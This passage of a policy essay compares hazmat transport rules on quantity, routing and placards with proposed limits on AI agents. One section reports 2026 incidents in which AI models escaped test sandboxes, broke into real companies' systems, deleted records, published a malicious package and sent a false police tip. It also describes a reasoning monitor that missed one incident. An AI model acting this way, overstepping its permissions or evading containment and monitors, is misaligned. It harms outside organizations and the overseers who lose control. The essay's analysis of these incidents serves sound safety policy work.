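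For gamma rays, the formula is Q = D / (e × t), where D is the dose limit, e is the hourly dose from one unit of activity, and t is half an hour. If 1 TBq of an isotope would give the bystander 100 mSv an hour, then Q is 50 / (100 × 0.5), or 1 TBq. The experts repeat the calculation for beta radiation, inhalation and skin contamination, with a limit of 500 mSv for skin doses. For noble gases, they replace skin contamination with immersion in a cloud of the gas. A2 is the lowest of these Q values.

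The thresholds for other duties are multiples of these values. A standard package, known as Type A, can hold up to 1 A2. A package containing more than 3,000 A2 requires a security plan. In the United States, special routing rules start at the Department of Energy's *Highway Route Controlled Quantity*, which is 3,000 A2 or 1,000 TBq, whichever is less.

Parts of the model are still arbitrary. Louis reports that experts recognized the 40 TBq ceiling on A1 and A2 as arbitrary in the 1990s but kept it, and that no document explains a separate 1,000 TBq ceiling on the Q values. But because the acceptable dose is written down, experts can recalculate the limits when the science improves. The IAEA did so in its 2025 regulations, which changed many A1 and A2 values and allow ten years for the transition, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025).

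### Loads that stay just under a limit

A hard limit gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, and regulators sometimes encourage them to. The Health and Safety Authority describes a company that delivers kerosene and the occasional gas cylinder, and advises it to stay within 1,000 points if possible. Five cylinders holding a total of 49 kilograms of gas use 147 points. Adding 42 drums of kerosene, at 20 liters each, brings the load to 987 points.

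That example doesn't show how many companies stay under the limit this way. An inspector could find out by plotting how many of a year's loads had each points total. A cluster just below 1,000, with few loads just above it, would suggest that companies were adjusting loads to fit. In Ireland, the data exist because the paperwork for an exempt load must state its points, but British drivers don't have to carry that paperwork for most small loads.

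A cluster wouldn't prove that the rule was failing. A company that splits 1,500 liters of group III paint between two vans makes the worst single accident smaller. But it also makes twice as many trips, and neither driver needs the certificate required to carry the full load.

Splitting is more worrying when the parts stay close together, because one accident can still release everything. Under the US placarding rules, a rail car loaded with containers needs no placard if none of the containers needs one. Two containers that each hold 900 pounds of packaged flammable liquid would therefore travel without placards, although together they hold nearly twice the threshold. The 3,000 A2 limit has a similar gap. It applies to single packages, so two packages of 2,000 A2 on one truck would both fall below it.

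The larger European exception, for "limited quantities," covers many goods in small bottles or cans, boxed in packages of up to 30 kilograms, with no limit on the number of packages. The Health and Safety Authority gives the example of a company shipping up to 10,000 liters of ethanol solution in 2.5-liter bottles. If the company used drums instead, the small-load exemption would end at 1,000 liters. The Health and Safety Executive explains that the box or tray is supposed to ensure an acceptable level of safety. That is reasonable for leaks, since one bottle can break without breaking the others, but a fire could burn all 4,000 bottles. A large truck carrying more than 8 tonnes of these packages must at least display a mark.

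Regulators can also limit the number of items. *Carriage of dangerous goods* (2023), a UK government document, exempts a vehicle carrying up to 500 household smoke detectors, each containing a tiny radioactive source. The limit is simple to check, and it accounts for the combined risk that can come from items too small to regulate individually.

### What to count for AI

AI has no single equivalent of weight. A regulator could count several things, each of which leaves something out.

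| Measure | What it indicates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model may be | Tools, permissions and number of users |
| Copies in use | How many places one fault could appear | What each copy is able to do |
| Users | How many people could be misled, or could misuse the system | People harmed who never used it |
| Actions per hour | How much could go wrong before someone intervenes | How serious each action is |
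| Money controlled | The largest direct financial loss | Injuries and indirect losses |
| Machines controlled | Physical reach | How many people depend on each machine |

Some measures of quantity are more useful in combination. If 1,000 assistants each send 20 messages an hour and nobody notices a fault for three hours, they will send 60,000 messages in that time. The number of copies alone would not distinguish these assistants from 1,000 that each send one message a day.

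Most of these counts matter little for the water utility's agent. It is a single copy that controls a few pumps and no money, but a whole city drinks the water. A regulator could deny such an agent any exemption for small numbers, as with cargo in transport category 0.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. According to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models have extra duties, such as testing them against attacks and reporting serious incidents.

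A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it over. A developer could therefore avoid the extra duties by stopping training slightly early, and the model would lose little ability.

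Compute thresholds have an advantage over capability thresholds because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test. But compute only measures what went into training, so it leaves out how operators use the model.

As computing becomes cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

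Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today, and the requirement halves every year. After two years it would take 10^25 operations, which is exactly the threshold, and after three years it would take half that. The threshold also ignores compute that a model uses after training. OpenAI's Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser, and the compute it used in that time would not count.

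Raising the threshold would exclude more harmless models, but also more dangerous ones. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it isn't dangerous. Allowing that argument would help with harmless models above the threshold, but not with dangerous ones below it. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

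The IAEA's experts could recalculate A2 because they had a dose to work back from. The 10^25 threshold does not come from any stated amount of harm, so regulators who want to revise it have to argue from scratch about where to set it.

### When many small failures happen together

Suppose a supplier runs 1,000 office assistants, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day. The supplier should expect one failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more assistants fail on the same day is about one in nine million.

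If every failure instead comes from a fault in the model the assistants share, the average is still one a day, but the failures happen together. No assistant fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day, which comes about once every three years.

Most real fleets would be somewhere between these extremes. If σ² is the variance of one assistant's losses and ρ is the correlation between any two assistants' losses, the variance of the average loss across N assistants is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). As the fleet grows, this variance approaches σ² × ρ, so adding more copies of the same model can't reduce the risk they share.

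Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this argument for banks and other financial firms. Both work for the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity. They show that when agents share a foundation model (a general model on which companies build their products), the average loss in the worst cases stays above a certain level, however many agents there are. Failures can also spread between agents through technical connections or because a compromised agent persuades others to act. Separating agents can limit this spread, but it doesn't remove the fault they share.

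Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. For irreversible harm, that conclusion depends on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the harmful action in time. This is reasonable for a payment that settles instantly but less so for email, because a supplier could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and cancel them if many assistants began behaving strangely at once. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe fitting the model to real data as an open problem. They show that a shared fault matters but do not estimate how often one occurs.

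Using several models also has drawbacks. If the supplier divided its 1,000 assistants equally among ten unrelated models, each with the same chance of a shared fault as the original, shared faults would occur about ten times as often, but each would affect only 100 assistants. The expected number of assistant failures would not change, and the supplier would have ten models to test and repair instead of one. Diversity is therefore worthwhile mainly when one large failure is worse than ten small ones. For example, clients of a failed accounting firm could normally turn to another firm, but not if every firm had failed at once.

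### Dividing a harmful task into harmless parts

Someone planning an attack might also deliberately split the work into small tasks and give them to different agents, accounts or companies. Each task could look innocent, and a filter that examines one request at a time might let them all through.

Banks deal with a similar tactic. US law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000, and to add together transactions they know the same person made on the same day. Deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

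Requests to AI systems are harder to add up than dollars because they have no common unit. A regulator can't calculate the total danger of three suspicious questions and a piece of computer code. Honest people divide their work in the same way, so a system that looked for fragments of a harmful project would flag many ordinary research teams. It would also have to link users across companies and examine what they wrote, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. A single developer can more easily look for patterns within its own accounts, but a determined person could use several developers' models or run an open one privately.

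### A limit for fleets of office assistants

Accidental failures across a fleet are easier to regulate because they depend on the number of assistants and what they can do, not on anyone's intentions. A regulator could start from an acceptable amount of harm, as the IAEA does. Suppose it decides that no single fault should expose the confidential records of more than 100,000 people. If it estimates that a faulty assistant with permission to send email could expose the records of 50 people an hour, and assumes that four hours pass before anyone stops the fault, the limit is 100,000 / (50 × 4), or 500 assistants.

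An assistant that only drafts messages for an employee to send would do damage more slowly. If the limit for such assistants were 5,000, the regulator could combine the two types just as ADR combines paint and lacquer. In a fleet with both types, 300 assistants that send messages would use 60 percent of the allowance and 1,000 that only draft them would use 20 percent, so the fleet would be below the limit at 80 percent.

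The regulator must also decide which assistants to add together. ADR counts everything on one vehicle because one crash or fire can release it all. For AI, the equivalent group is every assistant that one fault could affect, often all those that receive the same updates.

An accounting firm with 200 assistants that send email would be well under the limit. If its supplier served 400 such firms with the same system, the supplier would have 80,000 assistants, or 160 times the limit. The extra duties should therefore fall on the supplier. It might have to install each update on 1 percent of the assistants first, so that a fault that appeared quickly would reach 800 of them instead of 80,000. This would not catch a fault that stayed hidden until a particular date, so the supplier would also need a tested way to stop the whole fleet.

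To apply the rule, a regulator would need to know which model and version each assistant runs, who can update or stop it, what it is allowed to do, how many copies are active, and which assistants can send instructions to each other. The accounting firm knows its own assistants' permissions but not how many other firms use the same system. The developer of the underlying model can see how much customers use it but may not know what they have connected it to. If several suppliers build on that model, only the developer could see all of them. So each company would have to report its part to someone who could add up the total. The reports would need only counts and permissions, not the contents of anyone's email.

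A supplier could try to avoid the limit by giving the same model 160 different names, with 500 assistants under each. The regulator would have to ignore the names and count every assistant that a single faulty update could reach. If the supplier instead enforced a sending limit outside the model, so that no assistant could expose more than ten people's records an hour, the same formula would allow 2,500 assistants, because each one would be less dangerous.

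## Routing: limits on where cargo and agents may go

Limiting the quantity of a dangerous cargo makes the worst possible accident less severe, and so does keeping the cargo away from people. The United States has separate route rules for trucks and trains, and European countries have rules for road tunnels. The three sets of rules differ mainly in who chooses the route and on what grounds.

### Trucks

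US highway rules, in part 397 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require trucks carrying placarded cargo to stay away from heavily populated areas, places where crowds gather, tunnels, narrow streets and alleys, unless there is no practicable alternative. Convenience doesn't justify an exception, but drivers may make reasonable detours to load, unload, refuel, eat, rest or make repairs. A chlorine truck can therefore enter a city to reach the water plant, but it can't drive through one to save half an hour. The duty is hard to enforce in borderline cases because the rules don't define "heavily populated" and the carrier makes the first judgment about what is practicable.

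States that designate roads for these trucks must first analyze the risk to the public, and federal standards limit how long a detour they can require. If the existing route is at least 50 percent riskier than the proposed detour, the state may require the detour. If the existing route is riskier by less than 50 percent, the detour may add no more than 25 miles or 25 percent of the affected part of the trip, whichever is shorter. If the detour is at least as risky as the existing route, the state can't require it.

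Suppose a 40-mile road through a city has an expected harm of 0.012 people per trip, and the state prefers a 60-mile road around it with an expected harm of 0.010. The city road is 20 percent riskier, so the detour may add at most 10 miles. This one adds 20, so it fails the test. If the longer road's expected harm were only 0.008, the city road would be 50 percent riskier and the test would not limit the extra distance. The test prevents long detours for small gains in safety, but it compares total expected harm, so a detour can pass even if it puts one small town in more danger. A route designation that affects another state also needs that state's agreement or federal approval.

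Trucks carrying radioactive shipments above the activity threshold for special routing must use preferred routes, which are interstate highways and any alternatives that a state has designated. If an interstate beltway goes around a city, the truck must take it. The carrier selects preferred routes that reduce time on the road and writes a route plan in advance.

### Trains

Railroads have fewer routes to choose from, and another company may own the best alternative. PHMSA therefore requires each railroad to compare the available routes and choose one itself. In the 2018 regulations, this rule covers large loads of the more dangerous explosives, bulk containers of materials that are poisonous to inhale, the largest radioactive shipments, and trains with many tank cars of flammable liquid.

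Every year, the railroad counts its shipments of these materials on each route and writes an analysis of the dangers. It must ask state, local and tribal officials about possible terrorist targets near the track. It then identifies practicable alternatives, including any that would use another railroad's track, and compares the risks, including the risk of a catastrophic release. It may also consider cost. The railroad must use the practicable route with the least overall safety and security risk.

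An appendix lists 27 factors for the analysis, such as population density, track condition, trip length, past accidents, and the ability of local emergency services to respond, without specifying how to weight them. Two railroads with identical data could therefore choose different routes, much as different measures of risk usually produced different "best" routes for trucks.

Under the rule, severity determines which cargoes need a route comparison, and overall risk determines where they go. PHMSA wrote in its 2008 final rule that officials chose the cargoes by working through scenarios in which an accident or attack could be catastrophic. California's Public Utilities Commission wanted the list to include flammable liquids, among other materials, but PHMSA replied that their risks were not as great and left them out. A tank car of oil is less dangerous than one of chlorine, but oil often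 travels dozens of cars at a time. In 2013, a train of crude oil destroyed the center of Lac-Mégantic, and in 2015 PHMSA extended the rule to trains with many cars of flammable liquid.

Under the 2008 rule, railroads choose their own routes, though some commenters wanted the government to set them. The Federal Railroad Administration can order a different route if it finds a safer one that is practicable. It must first consult other agencies, including one that considers whether the alternative is affordable.

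There seems to be no public study or audit of how many shipments the rule rerouted or whether it put fewer people in danger. Outsiders would struggle to do one, because railroads may share their route analyses only with people who need to know, to avoid helping an attacker. A railroad could comply fully without changing any of its routes, and people living beside the track could not check its reasoning.

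### Tunnels

A tunnel traps heat and gas and gives people few ways out. ADR, the European road treaty, sorts tunnels into five categories by the worst event a cargo could cause inside. Each category bans all the cargo that the previous one bans, and more.

| Tunnel category | Additional cargo excluded |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Cargo that could cause a very large explosion |
| C | Cargo that could cause a large explosion or a large release of poison |
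| D | Cargo that could cause a large fire |
| E | Almost all other dangerous goods |

National authorities choose a category for each tunnel after considering its construction, its traffic and the alternative routes, and they can vary it by time of day. The treaty gives each substance a code that shows which tunnels it may not enter. Chlorine in a tank truck can't go through tunnels in category C, D or E, while chlorine in cylinders can use category C. The driver only has to compare the code with the sign at the entrance.

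This simple system can miss dangers that don't come from listed substances. In 1999, a truck carrying flour and margarine caught fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy, and 39 people died. Neither food counts as dangerous goods, so even a category E sign would not have kept the truck out. A rule that excluded only AI agents with dangerous capabilities could likewise miss dangers from other agents.

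### Washington's attempted ban

In January 2005, a train collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people. The next month, the council of Washington, DC, banned shipments of certain explosives, flammable gases and poisons within 2.2 miles of the US Capitol unless the carrier had a permit. A carrier could get one by showing that it had no practical alternative route. CSX, a railroad with tracks close to the Capitol, sued.

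The council was worried about the severity of an accident, because a chlorine car that ruptured near a crowd on the National Mall could kill a great many people. Cars just passing through also brought the city no benefit. CSX objected that detours would make trips longer and move the danger to other communities. If many cities passed similar bans, some cargo might have no legal route left.

Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose the chance of a release is 1 in 10 million per mile. The direct route is 300 miles long, including 10 in a city where a release would affect 50,000 people. The detour is 600 miles long, including 30 in towns where a release would affect 10,000. Everywhere else, a release would affect 100. The expected number of people affected per trip is about 0.053 on the direct route and 0.036 on the detour. The detour has lower expected harm and a much milder worst case,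 but it doubles the chance of a release somewhere, and most of the expected harm now falls on the towns. If the detour's track were in poor condition and releases were twice as likely per mile, its expected harm would rise to 0.071, above the direct route's, although its worst case would still be milder.

In May 2005, a federal appeals court sided with CSX in *CSX Transportation v. Williams*, finding that the railroad was likely to win because federal security rules already covered the subject. The decision was about who had the power to regulate, so it didn't settle which route was safer. In 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require the yearly comparisons. The resulting rules override state and local limits on the use of rail lines, except lines those governments own.

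That kept cities from pushing the cargo elsewhere, but it also left the people an accident would harm most dependent on a secret analysis by the company that pays for any detour.

### Route limits for AI agents

An AI agent's equivalent of a road network is the set of computers and services it can reach. Developers and operators can restrict that set by running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. They can also give the agent a list of permitted destinations and block everything else, which resembles the preferred routes for radioactive shipments, or keep it on a separate network from the systems that control machinery.

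An instruction to stay within the assigned task is closer to the general duty of truckers and, like that duty, depends on the recipient's judgment. Under an approach modeled on the tunnel system, the owner of a computer system would decide which agents may enter, based on the worst they could do inside. The outside organizations whose systems AI models entered in 2026 did not get to make that decision.

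### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, in a review of 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. By September, it had found a fourth. In all four, a model was doing a security exercise that involved breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

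Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of its records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after concluding that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

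Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation would not have corrected the two faults Anthropic found in the models' behavior. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

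OpenAI's best-known incident had a different cause. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to contain them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. In a third kind of case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

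In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on one of its web tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's form to send an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. When instructions list only forbidden actions, the model may do anything the author forgot to include. If they had listed permitted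 actions instead, forgetting one would have left the model unable to do something useful, which is usually a less harmful mistake.

OpenAI had similar trouble on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Restricting which websites the agents could read would not have prevented the posting without also restricting where they could write.

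### The limits that followed

In August, Anthropic asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt certain practices. Cyber tests should by default run in a sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. Testers should verify this setup before each evaluation. Before that, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the assigned task is possible, because agents often look beyond the permitted area when they can't complete the task within it.

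Anthropic also now says that testers should tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. That statement was false in the earlier incidents, and it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Monitoring software should also end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes outside its limits.

After the milder cases were discovered, Anthropic turned off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

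The improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The company's agents escaped a sandbox again in September, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models. In October, the company announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

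### Roads and networks

A truck that leaves its permitted route is still in one place, on a road where police can see it. An agent can reach any computer its network connects to, including ones nobody thought to list, and may do so without anyone noticing. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company didn't discover it until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found no other case as severe.

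A permitted destination can also lead to others. An agent that can only download from a public code library mainly risks bringing in bad software, but one that can also upload can affect everyone who installs what it publishes. The list of destinations therefore has to specify what the agent may do at each one.

Monitoring can make up for some gaps in the list, but it works badly if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behavior seen in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A log of network connections is less vulnerable to this problem because it records where the agent went rather than its reasons for going there.

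The more serious difficulty is that isolating an agent makes it much less useful. The accounting firm's assistant can't answer clients if it can't send email outside the firm, and the laboratory's agent needs access to scientific journals and a DNA supplier. Even Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need internet access. Trucking law has a milder form of this problem. Chlorine has to enter the city whose water it disinfects, so the law restricts through traffic but lets trucks reach their destinations. An operator could likewise give an agent only the connections its task requires, although a general-purpose assistant may need a great many.

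Closing a route can also move the danger elsewhere, as it does on the railroads. Testing a model in a sealed environment protects outsiders during the test, but if the model behaves differently on the real internet, its customers may be the first to find out. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

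### Routing the water utility's agent

The tunnel system suits the water utility best of the three hazmat designs, because the utility owns the systems it wants to protect. The utility could grade each part of its network by the worst event an agent could cause there, and use the grades to decide which agents to admit.

| Part of the network | Worst event | Agents admitted |
|---|---|---|
| General office files | Minor disclosure | Any approved agent |
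| Customer records | Large breach of privacy | Agents that can't send data outside the utility |
| Sensor readings | Staff overlook a treatment failure | Agents that can read but not alter the data |
| Dosing controls | Harmful water reaches the whole city | The dosing agent, through a separate controller that enforces limits |
| Alarms and emergency shutoff | Staff can't stop a harmful dose | None |

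The dosing agent would need access only to the sensor readings, the controller, and a way to message the staff on duty. It would have no web browser or email account. Readings could reach it through a one-way device that physically can't carry signals back to the sensors. The controller would accept nothing from the agent except a dose between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the agent needed weather forecasts, a simple program could fetch the expected rainfall and temperature and pass on only the numbers, so that a stranger couldn't influence the agent by hiding instructions in a web page.

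The utility also has to choose where to run the model. If it uses the developer's computers, the agent needs an outside connection, and dosing has to continue without the agent whenever that connection fails. Running the model at the plant would remove the need for this connection, but the utility would have to buy and maintain the hardware and might have to use a less capable model.

Connections missing from the utility's plan are the most likely to cause trouble, such as an equipment supplier's remote maintenance line or a laptop that an engineer plugs into both networks. Before the agent starts work, engineers should try to reach forbidden systems from the agent's position on the network. They should repeat the test whenever anyone changes the network. A technician can add a connection in minutes, and a yearly review like the railroads' would leave it open for months.

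The utility could go further and keep the agent off the control network, with an engineer copying each dose from one screen to another. The agent would then have no direct route to the pumps, but an engineer who copies dozens of numbers a day will eventually mistype one, so the controller would need the same limits on the dose.

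## Placards: telling others what is on board

Staff at a tunnel entrance can turn back a tank of chlorine only if they recognize it. Route limits and much of the response to a crash therefore rely on signs that strangers can read. A placard lets inspectors, other drivers and fire crews adjust what they do, but it doesn't restrain anyone by itself. It works only if they see it, believe it and know how to respond.

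### The two placarding tables

US law, as published in the eCFR, divides the cargoes that need placards into two tables. Table 1 covers cargoes that need placards in any quantity. It includes poison gas, the more dangerous explosives, liquids that are poisonous to inhale, some temperature-controlled organic peroxides, and radioactive packages with the highest category of label. Table 2 covers most other hazardous materials, such as flammable liquids, and the 454-kilogram threshold for cans and drums applies to them.

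The difference reflects how far the harm can spread. Regulators are especially strict about inhalation poisons because an uncontrolled release can endanger large numbers of people, according to a joint notice by the US transportation and homeland security departments (Federal Register, 2004). Gas from one leaking cylinder can overcome a firefighter who walks up without breathing equipment. A few cans of solvent mainly endanger people close by, and they add little to the danger a fire crew already expects, since a large truck's own fuel tanks may hold more than 454 kilograms of diesel.

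A carrier may use a simpler sign for some mixed loads. Suppose a truck carries 300 kilograms of flammable liquid in drums and 300 kilograms of corrosives. The combined load exceeds the threshold, but the carrier may display a single placard reading "DANGEROUS" instead of one for each hazard. If the truck picks up 1,000 kilograms or more of one category at one site, it must display that category's own placard. The general sign saves effort, but a firefighter who sees it doesn't know whether the main danger is fire or acid.

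The law is also meant to keep placards believable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Placarding* prohibits placards for hazards that aren't on board and bans slogans such as "Drive Safely" on signs that people could mistake for placards. An emptied tank must normally keep its placards until someone has cleaned out the dangerous residue and vapor. Carriers may display correct placards on loads too small to need them.

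### From the roadside to the paperwork

Emergency crews learn about a load in stages as they get closer to it and have more time.

| Source | What it shows | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Placard on the vehicle | Type of hazard, by color, symbol and class number | Fire crews, police, other drivers, rail yard and tunnel staff |
| Identification number on a tank | The material, or a group of similar materials | Fire crews looking up advice |
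| Shipping paper | Name, class, quantity and an emergency telephone number | Inspectors, transport workers, and responders who can reach it |
| Emergency response information | How to handle a fire, leak or injury | Responders, and the driver or train crew |

A firefighter who sees a poison gas placard through binoculars can stop upwind and put on breathing equipment. The four-digit number leads to a page in a standard guidebook with advice on protecting the public and dealing with a leak. The shipping paper lists the quantity.

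Placards are also useful when nothing has gone wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Role of Hazardous Material Placards In Transportation Safety and Security* (2003) describes how rail workers use them to position cars safely within a train, and how police use them to spot trucks on prohibited roads. According to the study, without placards fire crews would have to treat every crash as the most dangerous kind until they learned otherwise. They would close highways more often and evacuate more schools and hospitals, and longer closures would expose crews to secondary accidents, a major cause of death and injury among responders. Much of the benefit of placards is therefore that crews can take fewer precautions when a crashed truck doesn't have one.

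### The dispute over removing placards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some security officials worried that placards would help terrorists pick targets. At a workshop in September 2002, a representative of the Office of Homeland Security warned that someone could use placards to find a shipment and seize it for an attack.

The 2003 study recommended keeping the placards, partly because attackers who plan for years have other ways to identify cargo. The study also argued that an opportunist can't tell from a placard how much is inside, since many placarded tanks hold only residue. But placards that don't distinguish full tanks from empty ones are also less useful to firefighters, which weakens the second argument.

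In August 2004 the two departments nevertheless asked for comments on removing placards and other identifying marks from rail tank cars that carried inhalation poisons. About 10 million tons of these materials traveled by rail each year. In the Federal Register notice, the departments also noted that a company's name or a distinctive paint scheme could reveal a car's contents even without a placard.

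According to Firehouse's *Security Vs. Safety*, the International Association of Fire Chiefs opposed any reduction in placarding until a replacement had been proved effective, fully funded, and taught to fire and police crews. Those conditions were hard to meet because an electronic system would have needed readers for more than a million responders, many of them volunteers in small towns with little money and high turnover. Placards also follow an international standard, so a change could have disrupted shipments at ports and at the Canadian and Mexican borders.

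In April 2005, Chertoff (2005) announced in *Remarks by Secretary of Homeland Security Michael Chertoff* that his department recommended keeping the placards, as the firefighters wanted. He acknowledged a real risk that placards would mark targets for attackers, but wanted to reduce it by improving rail security in other ways until a technology could adequately warn responders while concealing the cargo from attackers. The Department of Homeland Security (2005) based the recommendation on a review of alternative technologies as well as on responders' views.

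Chertoff's reasoning is sound partly because spills, which firefighters dealt with every day, were far more common than attacks. Removing placards would have helped only against an attacker who depended on them to find a target. If he found one anyway, the lack of placards would have made the emergency harder to handle.

### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire started. Five of the tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastic.

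The tank cars had placards, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the fire had made them unreadable to responders. It recommended that PHMSA require placards that can survive fires and accidents. The train's crew had a list of the cars and their cargo, but they had uncoupled the locomotives and moved them about a mile from the fire. Norfolk Southern had the same information on its computers but was slow to send it to the emergency services. The NTSB concluded that this delay needlessly prolonged responders' and the public's exposure to the hazards.

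Better lists would not have solved every problem. Three days later, responders knew what was in the tanks, but officials let contractors release and burn the vinyl chloride because they had been told that the tanks might explode. The gas's manufacturer doubted that a dangerous reaction was happening, but Norfolk Southern and its contractors did not pass those doubts to the official in charge. The NTSB found that the burn had been unnecessary.

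According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a rule PHMSA issued in June 2024 requires every railroad that carries hazardous materials to keep both a paper and an electronic list of them. The list must show the materials' quantity and position on the train, the train's origin and destination, emergency response information, and a contact at the railroad. The railroad must update the electronic list before the train continues, and must phone the local emergency call center immediately after an accident.

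The six largest railroads soon asked for more time. In a letter to their trade association, PHMSA (2025) agreed not to enforce the rule against them until June 24, 2026, a year after they were due to comply. The association had said that at least two railroads needed new software, up to 5 percent of one railroad's network had no cellular coverage, and two others each had to train more than 10,000 employees. PHMSA asked railroads that used the extra time to document which requirements they weren't meeting and what they were doing instead. It also urged them to begin the emergency calls early, since those needed less new technology.

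PHMSA strongly discouraged requests for another extension, and there seems to be no public notice of one, so the rule should now apply in full to the largest railroads. A May 2026 draft bill from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would have put a similar requirement for real-time electronic lists into federal law, making the requirement harder for a later administration to withdraw.

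Information about an AI agent could disappear in the same way. If attackers took over the laboratory's server, they could erase the agent's label and the record of its actions. The DNA supplier and the model's developer would need their own copies, and the university would need a way to reach the right person at each company at any hour.

### What exists for AI agents

Nobody has created a standard danger sign for AI agents, but developers and governments have introduced several measures that partly serve the same purpose.

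| AI counterpart | Closest hazmat equivalent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identifier on an agent's web requests | Identification number | In voluntary use |
| Notice to people that they are dealing with AI | Placard | Required in the EU since August 2026, with exceptions |
| Published description of a model's dangers | Shipping paper | Common among large developers; partly required in California |
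| Danger grade shown to each service an agent contacts | Placard | Proposal only |
| Register of high-risk systems | Carrier and shipper registration | EU duty due in December 2027 |
| Incident reports to government | Accident reports | Required in California and, for the most powerful models, the EU; due in New York in January 2027 |

A signed identifier lets a website verify which company's agent is visiting. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The identifier doesn't show what the agent can do or who told it to visit.

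The Model Context Protocol provides even less. When an agent's software connects to a tool, it sends its name and version number, but the protocol doesn't require proof of either. The name and version number don't show whether a person approves each action or whether the agent also controls a city's water supply.

The EU's notice requirement concerns people, so it helps more when a client receives an email from the office assistant than when a computer receives an order from the laboratory's agent. A danger grade for services would have to cover the second case. It might show the agent's tier, the organization responsible, whether a person approves the agent's actions, and a number to call if the agent misbehaves.

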